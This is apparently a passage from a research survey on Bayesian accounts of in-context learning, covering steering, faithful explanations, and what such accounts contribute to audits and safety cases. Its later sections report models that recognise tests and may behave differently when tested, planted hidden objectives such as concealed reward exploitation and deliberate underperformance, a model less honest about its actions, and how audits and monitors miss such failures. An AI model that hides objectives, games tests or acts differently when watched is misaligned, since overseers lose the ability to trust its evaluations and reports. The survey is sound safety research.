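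Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments used five personas, such as psychopathy and narcissism, each with 1,000 statements. The model was asked whether it would say a given statement and had to answer yes or no. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona. They measured the probability that the model's next answer would also fit it.

They built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations for answers that did not fit the persona from its average activations for answers that did. They added a multiple of this vector at the single layer where it had the most effect, layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Negative multiples pushed the model away from the persona.

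The theory compares the persona with its complement, meaning any behaviour that doesn't fit it. Every example fits the persona, so for an ideal learner the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Bigelow and colleagues discount it with the same kind of power law that Wurgaft and colleagues used for training. For steering, they assume that the log-odds of a concept depend linearly on the activations, so adding m copies of the vector changes the log-odds by a fixed amount for each copy. Together, these assumptions give

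log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, a is the strength of the vector, and γ and α set how quickly evidence accumulates.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model starts with a 2% chance of a persona answer and reaches 50% after 16 examples, because √16 = 4, which cancels b. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the model reaches 50% after 4 examples, and if steering subtracts 2, it needs 36.

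Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona. Each fit used 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, and each average covered 100 random prompts. They left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and used the rest to predict the results at those strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted probabilities had a mean correlation of 0.98 with the model's, and the predicted numbers of examples needed to reach 50% had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual numbers. Correlations were similar for Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although Qwen's was 0.91 for the 50% point. The fit was also weaker, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits the models already tended to show.

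Some of this agreement is easy to get because many of the averages lie on long plateaus near a probability of one, which raises the correlation, and most of the held-out strengths fall between fitted ones. The 50% point is a stricter test because it depends on where the behaviour changes. The fit uses averages, so it does not show that the formula predicts a model's answer to any particular prompt.

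Bigelow and colleagues built the vector from persona answers, so it is unsurprising that it makes those answers more likely. It is more informative that the vector's effect adds to the effect of the examples on the log-odds scale, because the vector could have worked only when there were few examples, or its effect could have grown with each added example. A general push towards "yes" does not explain the result, because "no" fits the persona for half of the statements.

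The word "prior" is harder to justify. With only two hypotheses, a fixed change in the log-odds could come from a different prior or from one more piece of evidence, and the formula has the same form as any logistic regression on m and N^(1−α). But the formula does distinguish steering from extra examples. A given amount of steering always adds the same amount to the log-odds, while the effect of extra examples depends on how many the prompt already has. With the numbers above, nine more examples add 3 if the prompt was empty but only 1 if it already had 16.

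This supports a limited kind of faithfulness without a circuit. Within a certain range, the theory describes how steering along one direction in one layer changes a model's answers. Beyond that range, the answers fall back to chance, even with many examples in the prompt. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues do not know where the network weighs the examples or whether it uses anything like a known algorithm for Bayesian inference.

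The theory also assumes that examples move the activations along the steering direction. A result from Bigelow and colleagues makes this less certain. They expected vectors built from prompts with several examples to be more effective, but these were weaker than vectors of the same length built from a single question. A researcher could test the assumption directly by copying the activations' position along the steering direction from a prompt with 16 examples into one with none. In the numerical case above, 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds, so if the assumption holds, the chance of a persona answer should rise from 2% to 50%.

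### Mappings that make any network pass

Swap tests require a mapping between the theory's variables and the network's activations, and researchers usually fit this mapping by computer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each input leaves a distinct state in every layer, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has enough parts in a suitable order.

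The table program shows how this can happen. Suppose someone claims that it is really an updater. As long as the program's state records which sequence it has received, a complicated mapping can assign each state the correct posterior. To set the posterior to 1/65, the mapping selects the state for blue, blue, blue. It can also pass the question about the first ball by selecting the state for red, blue, blue, blue, blue, a sequence that starts with red and has the same posterior. Every swap then gives the right answer, even though the mapping applies Bayes' rule and the program does not.

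Sutter and colleagues showed that something similar happens in practice. They tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Swap accuracy reached 100% with a flexible mapping in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Swap accuracy followed the models' ability much more closely when the mappings were linear.

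An unrestricted mapping can therefore make the theory fit anything, just as an unrestricted prior can. One remedy is to test the mapping on material it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the test sentences, the flexible mapping failed. For the urns, a researcher could fit the mapping on some sequences and test it on others, and run the same procedure on an untrained network for comparison.

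Researchers can also allow only simple mappings, but this assumes that the network stores its variables in a simple way. A linear mapping, for example, would have missed the beliefs in the hand-built transformer that Shai and colleagues mention. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Bayesian theories offer some guidance. Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, so a single direction is a reasonable first place to look. Bigelow and colleagues' steering test is less exposed to this problem than most because they fixed the direction before fitting the formula.

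### Several circuits for one network

Circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

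Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each circuit by treating its neurons as logic gates. A circuit could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, they found 159 mappings with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

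These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations. But the two candidate algorithms are different, and both passed. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. In their experiments, larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks.

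These networks are all tiny, and none is a transformer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but say that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales should explain why. They checked one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Finding a circuit therefore doesn't guarantee a unique or faithful explanation. Gibson and colleagues chose their circuits partly by removing everything else and checking that the circuits still reproduced the network's forecasts, and all 85 XOR circuits pass that kind of test. Their task-vector swaps are stronger evidence because they tested what one part of the circuit contributes. Bayesian accounts and circuits both need this kind of support when one is offered without the other.

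Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher may not need to choose between explanations that predict a network equally well and are equally useful for controlling it. In the urn game, a network that stores the posterior and one that stores the number of surplus reds respond identically to every swap, so the difference doesn't matter for many purposes.

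The two explanations predict different forecasts if the urns change. Suppose the network also handles urns that are 60% and 40% red, and the researcher copies its state after red, red, blue from a run with the original urns into a run with these. If the state encodes a posterior of 0.8, the network should forecast red with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it encodes a surplus of one red, the posterior for the new urns would be 0.6 and the forecast 0.52. Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends on which interventions researchers have tried.

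### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere. They suggest grading it by model and task, or by the range of inputs on which the explanation holds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, adds that existing measures of faithfulness are based on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Recording which tests an account has passed is therefore more informative than giving it a single score.

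For Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, the tests can be arranged by how much they reveal about the inside of the model.

| What agrees with the theory | Main studies |
|---|---|
| Forecasts on the kind of data used in training | Raventós and colleagues; Wakayama and Suzuki |
| Forecasts in new conditions, including predicted errors | Feder and Urbanke; Wurgaft and colleagues, for longer training runs |
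| Internal activations from which a probe can read beliefs or uncertainty | Shai and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues |
| One type of answer after a push on the activations | Bigelow and colleagues |
| Several forecasts after an internal swap or push | Gibson and colleagues; Mohammadpour and Franke |
| Several forecasts, and their later revision, after swaps on new tasks with a mapping fixed in advance | None of these studies |

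An account can pass a test lower in the table without passing every test above it. Bigelow and colleagues fit the prior and the strength of the evidence to the model's answers, so their formula, unlike Feder and Urbanke's reference predictor, has not predicted a new model's behaviour in advance. Failing the first test is more serious. Dalal and colleagues' network did not make the Bayesian forecasts for renamed shifts, so the theory that it updates on those rules is false, regardless of what a probe might find inside the network.

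The two studies in the fifth row support different parts of the Bayesian account. Gibson and colleagues' swap shows that the network uses a representation of the task, but the swap replaced one clear-cut task with another and did not test degrees of belief. Mohammadpour and Franke changed a degree of belief, but in a network that had at most two pieces of evidence to combine.

Both studies used small networks. Bigelow and colleagues tested large language models, but their evidence is averaged over many prompts and covers one kind of answer and a limited range of steering.

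## What can a Bayesian account support in an audit or a safety case?

Evidence averaged over many prompts is enough for some safety claims and much too weak for others. An audit is a search for unwanted behaviour in a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and call the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI systems "nascent".

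Bayesian accounts of language models have so far predicted averages, so they are much better suited to supporting claims about average behavior than claims that a model will never do something. For example, a developer might claim that ten examples of flattery in a prompt raise the chance of a flattering answer from 5% to 60%. A few surprising answers would not refute that claim, whereas a single act of sabotage would refute the claim that a model will never sabotage the code it writes.

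### Forecasting the effect of examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how a model's behaviour changes as examples accumulate. The formula treats every example in a prompt as equally typical of one task. If latent task m has prior ρₘ and gives each example a probability of Pₘ, its posterior weight after n examples is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ. Averaging the tasks' forecasts with these weights gives

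expected probability of the next example = Σₘ ρₘPₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘPₘⁿ.

For a run of reds in the urn game, this gives the familiar forecasts of 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765.

To make the formula practical, Arora and colleagues group a task's rivals together. They also multiply n by a fitted number K, because some examples carry more information than others:

(ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)).

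Here ρ₊ is the task's prior and P₊ is the probability the task gives to its own examples. The corresponding numbers for the rivals are ρ₋ and P₋.

The formula separates two effects that training could have on an unwanted behaviour such as flattery. Training could lower ρ₊, so that the model rarely starts to flatter, or lower P₊, so that the model flatters less even in a context full of flattery. With P₊ at 0.8, P₋ at 0.2 and K at 1, each flattering example multiplies the odds on flattery by four. Starting from a prior of 1%, the odds pass even at the fourth example. Cutting the prior a hundredfold, to 0.01%, delays this only to the seventh. But if training lowers P₊ to 0.3, the probability of a flattering answer never rises above 0.3, however many examples the prompt contains.

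Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian formula with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve on GINC, the synthetic dataset of hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues designed. When they fitted each formula to all the data, the typical error was 2.8% of the average probability for the Bayesian formula and 2.7% for the others. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula did best, with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five concepts, which matches how the team generated the data.

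They then trained the GINC networks further on just one of the five concepts. After enough training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that concept, and larger networks needed more training before the shift. The fitted probabilities within each concept also changed, so the idea that such training affects only the prior holds at best for small amounts of training. Direct preference optimization, which trains a network on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed what the networks had learned about every concept, including the preferred one. All four formulas fitted worse as this training went on.

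The results for language models are less decisive. Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and harmful requests. The average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula and between 16.0% and 16.8% for the others, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. For individual models, the Bayesian formula's error ranged from 7% to 29%. In a separate comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that instruction tuning had lowered the prior of harmful behaviours, but that the model could still return to them.

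Given this last finding, a developer can ask whether any safety training lowered only the prior or also the level that the behaviour eventually reaches. The eventual level is easy to observe directly, but the estimate of the prior depends on the formula. With P₊ at 0.8, a prior of 1% and a P₋ of 0.2 give an opening probability of 0.206, and so do a prior of 10% and a P₋ of 0.14. Only the rest of the curve can separate these two explanations, and formulas with no prior fit that curve about as well as the Bayesian one. Arora and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it.

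The later formula from Bigelow and colleagues gives each further example less weight, while the formula from Arora and colleagues weights every example equally. Suppose that under both formulas, 16 examples offset a prior log-odds of −4. If training lowers the log-odds to −8, Arora and colleagues' formula predicts that offsetting it will take 32 examples. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts 64 if evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples. A safety case that relied on either number would need tests of the model in question at about that prompt length.

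### Choosing what to test

A forecast can also tell testers where to look. No one can try every prompt, so a prompt that triggers unwanted behaviour may escape testing. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, propose searching over latent tasks instead of searching directly over prompts. The tester gives each possible continuation a score, for example 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If the model is an exact Bayesian predictor, then

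expected score of a prompt = Σ over tasks (task's expected score × task's posterior after the prompt).

In the urn game, let the score be 1 if the next two balls are both red and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 0.64 for urn A and 0.04 for urn B. After red, red, blue, the posterior for A is 0.8, so the prompt's expected score is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. The tester can calculate this without running the model again, and can see that raising it requires more evidence for urn A.

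Like Aswadi and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated the prior by predictive Monte Carlo. They generated 5,000 sequences from an empty prompt and could reuse them for any number of scores. They tried the method on two small transformers that handle only the symbols 0 and 1. One had learned to predict flips of coins with unknown bias, and the other had learned to predict Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities.

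The results were mixed. When the goal was to make the Markov-chain network imitate a target process using a six-symbol prompt, the method based on latent tasks usually found one of the best three of the 64 possible prompts. An established method that searches prompts directly, using the network's gradients, found prompts with an average rank between 5 and 16. On the coin network, direct search generally did as well or better. It was also clearly better when the goal was a balanced sequence of brackets after a 50-symbol prompt. Its prompts produced a balanced sequence 61% of the time, compared with about 2% for the latent-task method.

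Baker and colleagues say that real-world transformers fit the latent-posterior model "at best loosely". They also cite Shai and colleagues' probes as a sign that trained transformers maintain and update a posterior, but the probes found correlations, which don't establish that. For a language model, a tester would have to choose the latent tasks by hand, and a poor choice would limit the search.

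The sampling also creates a problem for safety, because it is most likely to miss unwanted behaviours that the model almost never produces spontaneously. A latent task with a prior of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 5,000 samples, and the method can't steer towards a task that doesn't appear.

### Rare failures

The same problem affects any account that researchers judge by its average fit. The total variation distance between two forecasts can never exceed 1, so a complete departure from the Bayesian predictor on 1 prompt in 100,000 adds at most 0.00001 to a model's mean distance. Agarwal and colleagues reported a mean of 0.018 for their network trained on hidden Markov models, one of the closest fits in the literature. That is 1,800 times as large as 0.00001, and even if the true mean is nearer the 0.007 implied by their other figures, it is still about 700 times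 as large. They averaged over 2,000 sequences, so a fault that affects 1 sequence in 100,000 would have had only a 2% chance of appearing in their data.

The table program from the urn game can have such a fault and still make excellent forecasts. Suppose someone overwrites its entry for one particular sequence of five reds and five blues, so that it forecasts red with probability 0 instead of 0.5. That sequence occurs in about 1 in 9,500 ten-draw games. A tester who plays 3,000 games has a 73% chance of never seeing the sequence.

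Direct testing for failures has a similar limit. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. So 3,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that answers ten million prompts a day would fail about 10,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Prompts written from one template are not independent trials, and the bound applies only to the kind of inputs the testers sampled.

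A tester can also use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose the tester starts at 1% and assumes the objective would be visible in the model's response to 1 prompt in 100,000. Three thousand clean trials lower the probability only to 0.97%, because a model with the objective would pass all of them 97% of the time.

Unfamiliar conditions are harder still, because testers have no sample from them. The log-loss theorem places no constraint on contexts that never occur in training, and Dalal and colleagues' network stopped recognizing shifts when its symbols received new names in every sequence. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access,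 built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions. A Bayesian formula fitted to short tasks would also have lacked data on these failures.

### Models that recognize tests

Inference from tests to deployment also assumes that a model behaves the same way in both. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the record came from a test, choosing the questions that worked best for that model.

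Given one record from a test and one from real use, the models rated the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. Li and colleagues also found a bias in this type of measurement and adjusted for it. About 11% of the variation in the ratings of real-use records depended on which model had written the record.

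Their result concerns an ability, since the models were answering a direct question. It does not show that they would consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or act differently if they did, but there is evidence for both. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic saw the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rise from 20% to 80% during training. They treat this rate as a lower bound, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between test and deployment prompts in all six models it examined. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

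Findings conflict on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests more often in one setting than in the other by a margin above 1%. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated awareness of being tested has little effect on its behaviour. Developers therefore need to measure the effect in each model rather than infer it from recognition alone.

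Where the effect is strong, it can greatly reduce the value of a clean test record. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, so the failure rate in deployment could be as high as 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognizes every test, the trials put no upper limit on that rate.

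Close agreement with Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that a model will behave the same way in tests and in real use. "This is a test" can be a latent task, and an artificial scenario or an unusually neat question is evidence for it. If tests and real use differed in its training data, a perfect Bayesian predictor would use that evidence and predict different continuations in the two settings.

### Audits for hidden objectives

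Researchers study audits by planting an objective in a model and asking people or other models to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this, and three of four auditing teams discovered the objective. Taylor and colleagues ran a similar exercise that year with models that deliberately underperformed, and the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports both results and introduces a larger test to find out which tools help.

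Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess, which worked better on some than on others. The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

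| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied contexts in which the target plays the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus answers after a push on the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

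The best tools worked on the models' outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Pushing the models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, which wasted the auditor's effort.

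Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 audits through ordinary conversation, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often interpret, and in 14 of 16 with another model trained to describe activations in words. But with two of the output-based tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

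*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger result for sparse autoencoders. The researchers planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert, and the feature for the objective ranked first in all six runs across two model families. However, they ranked features by comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that did not, and an auditor who doesn't know the objective cannot make that comparison.

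None of the 13 sets of tools in AuditBench included a Bayesian model of the target, but one could help auditors check a suspicion. If they suspected that training had suppressed a model's flattery without removing it, they could fit Arora and colleagues' formula before and after that training. They would have to think of flattery first, because the formula needs examples of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was harder than checking it. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles.

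All of these objectives were planted deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues note that objectives instilled by narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that develop more gradually, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's success carries over to natural behaviours. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, especially if the auditors' tools would miss many planted ones.

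### Proofs built on mechanisms

Given these results, defenders of behavioural accounts can fairly reply that evidence about mechanisms is incomplete too. Suppose researchers trace a network's circuit and find that it works like the counter program. The network could still contain another component that takes over after one particular sequence, and experiments on typical sequences would not reveal it. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that nothing else in the network can change the forecast by much.

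In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues turned explanations of a network into proofs of a lower bound on its accuracy on a stated set of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound. A good explanation makes the proof shorter or the bound tighter.

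In the urn example, proving that the table's forecasts are correct requires checking all 2,047 entries. The counter's forecast depends only on d, the number of surplus reds, which can take 21 values in up to ten draws. Once someone has shown that the counter computes d correctly and uses nothing else, 21 checks cover every sequence. If the counter also reacted to the order of the draws, the explanation would be wrong, and the proof would fail or give a much weaker bound. Gross and colleagues therefore use the tightness of the bound to measure how faithful an explanation is.

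An explanation of a trained network leaves out many small effects, and a proof based on it has to allow for all of them. Suppose there are 100 such effects, each of which can shift a result by up to 0.01. In the worst case they all shift it in the same direction, for a total of 1, although independent effects would typically add up to about 0.1. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and identify their build-up as a main obstacle. They suggest bounding the typical case instead of the worst case. That would tighten the bound, but a safety claim would lose the main advantage of a proof, because a typical-case bound need not cover a deliberately hidden exception.

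Gross and colleagues worked with one-layer transformers without MLPs that find the largest of several numbers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extends the approach to crosscoders, which describe a network's activations with one set of features shared across layers. It builds up, layer by layer, a bound on the difference between the network's final activations and those the crosscoder's features predict. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes related work that proves a circuit agrees with its network over a whole region of inputs, but notes that both kinds of proof still work only on small models.

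A compact proof for a Bayesian account would bound the gap between a network's forecasts and the posterior predictive. For safety, it matters whether the proof bounds the average gap or the largest one. Proving that a network is accurate on 99.9% of a set of inputs removes sampling uncertainty but still allows the network to fail on 1 input in 1,000. A bound on the largest gap would rule out the table's overwritten entry, though only for the sequences the proof covers.

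### What developers' safety cases ask for

Developers cannot wait until proofs of this kind cover their largest models. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible. It asked instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

By 2026, OpenAI was using safety cases to help decide whether to proceed with a model. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and conducts a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or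 from internal use to public release. It acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on isolating models from the internet.

This approach assumes that any single piece of evidence may be wrong. For example, OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These classifiers need only be reliable warning signs, so a correlation too weak to establish a mechanism can still be useful in a monitor. The correlation must also hold in situations where the model misbehaves, which developers have to test separately.

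Behavioural evidence can be enough to stop a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI withdrew the planned release without needing to know the mechanism behind these failures. Passing a test supports a much narrower conclusion, because the model may fail on inputs outside the test or behave well only because it recognizes the test.

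A Bayesian forecast could support one step of a safety case, such as the claim that an unwanted behaviour stays below a stated rate in conversations up to a certain length. To be useful, the forecast would need to specify the model, the type of conversation and the margin of error before testing. The table lists what would need to accompany the forecast to support this and other claims.

| Safety claim | What a Bayesian account adds | What else the claim needs |
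|---|---|---|
| A given number of examples changes a behaviour by a stated amount | A forecast with a measurable error | Tests on the same model at the relevant prompt lengths |
| Training has made an unwanted behaviour less likely | Separate estimates of the prior and of the level the behaviour eventually reaches | A comparison with formulas that have no prior, and results from several models |
| Testers have tried the most dangerous contexts | Suggestions for where behaviour should change fastest | A search that does not depend on the chosen latent tasks |
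| Failures occur on fewer than 1 in 100,000 prompts | Nothing, if only its average fit is known | About 300,000 clean, independent trials on representative prompts, or a proof that covers them |
| The model behaves in deployment as it does in tests | A reason for doubt, since signs of a test are evidence the model can use | Tests that the model cannot recognize, and monitoring in deployment |
| The model has no hidden objective | A way to check a specific suspicion | Open-ended audits with tools that have found hidden objectives in comparable models |
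| The model reaches its answers by weighing evidence | Variables to look for inside the network | Interventions that change several forecasts as the theory predicts |
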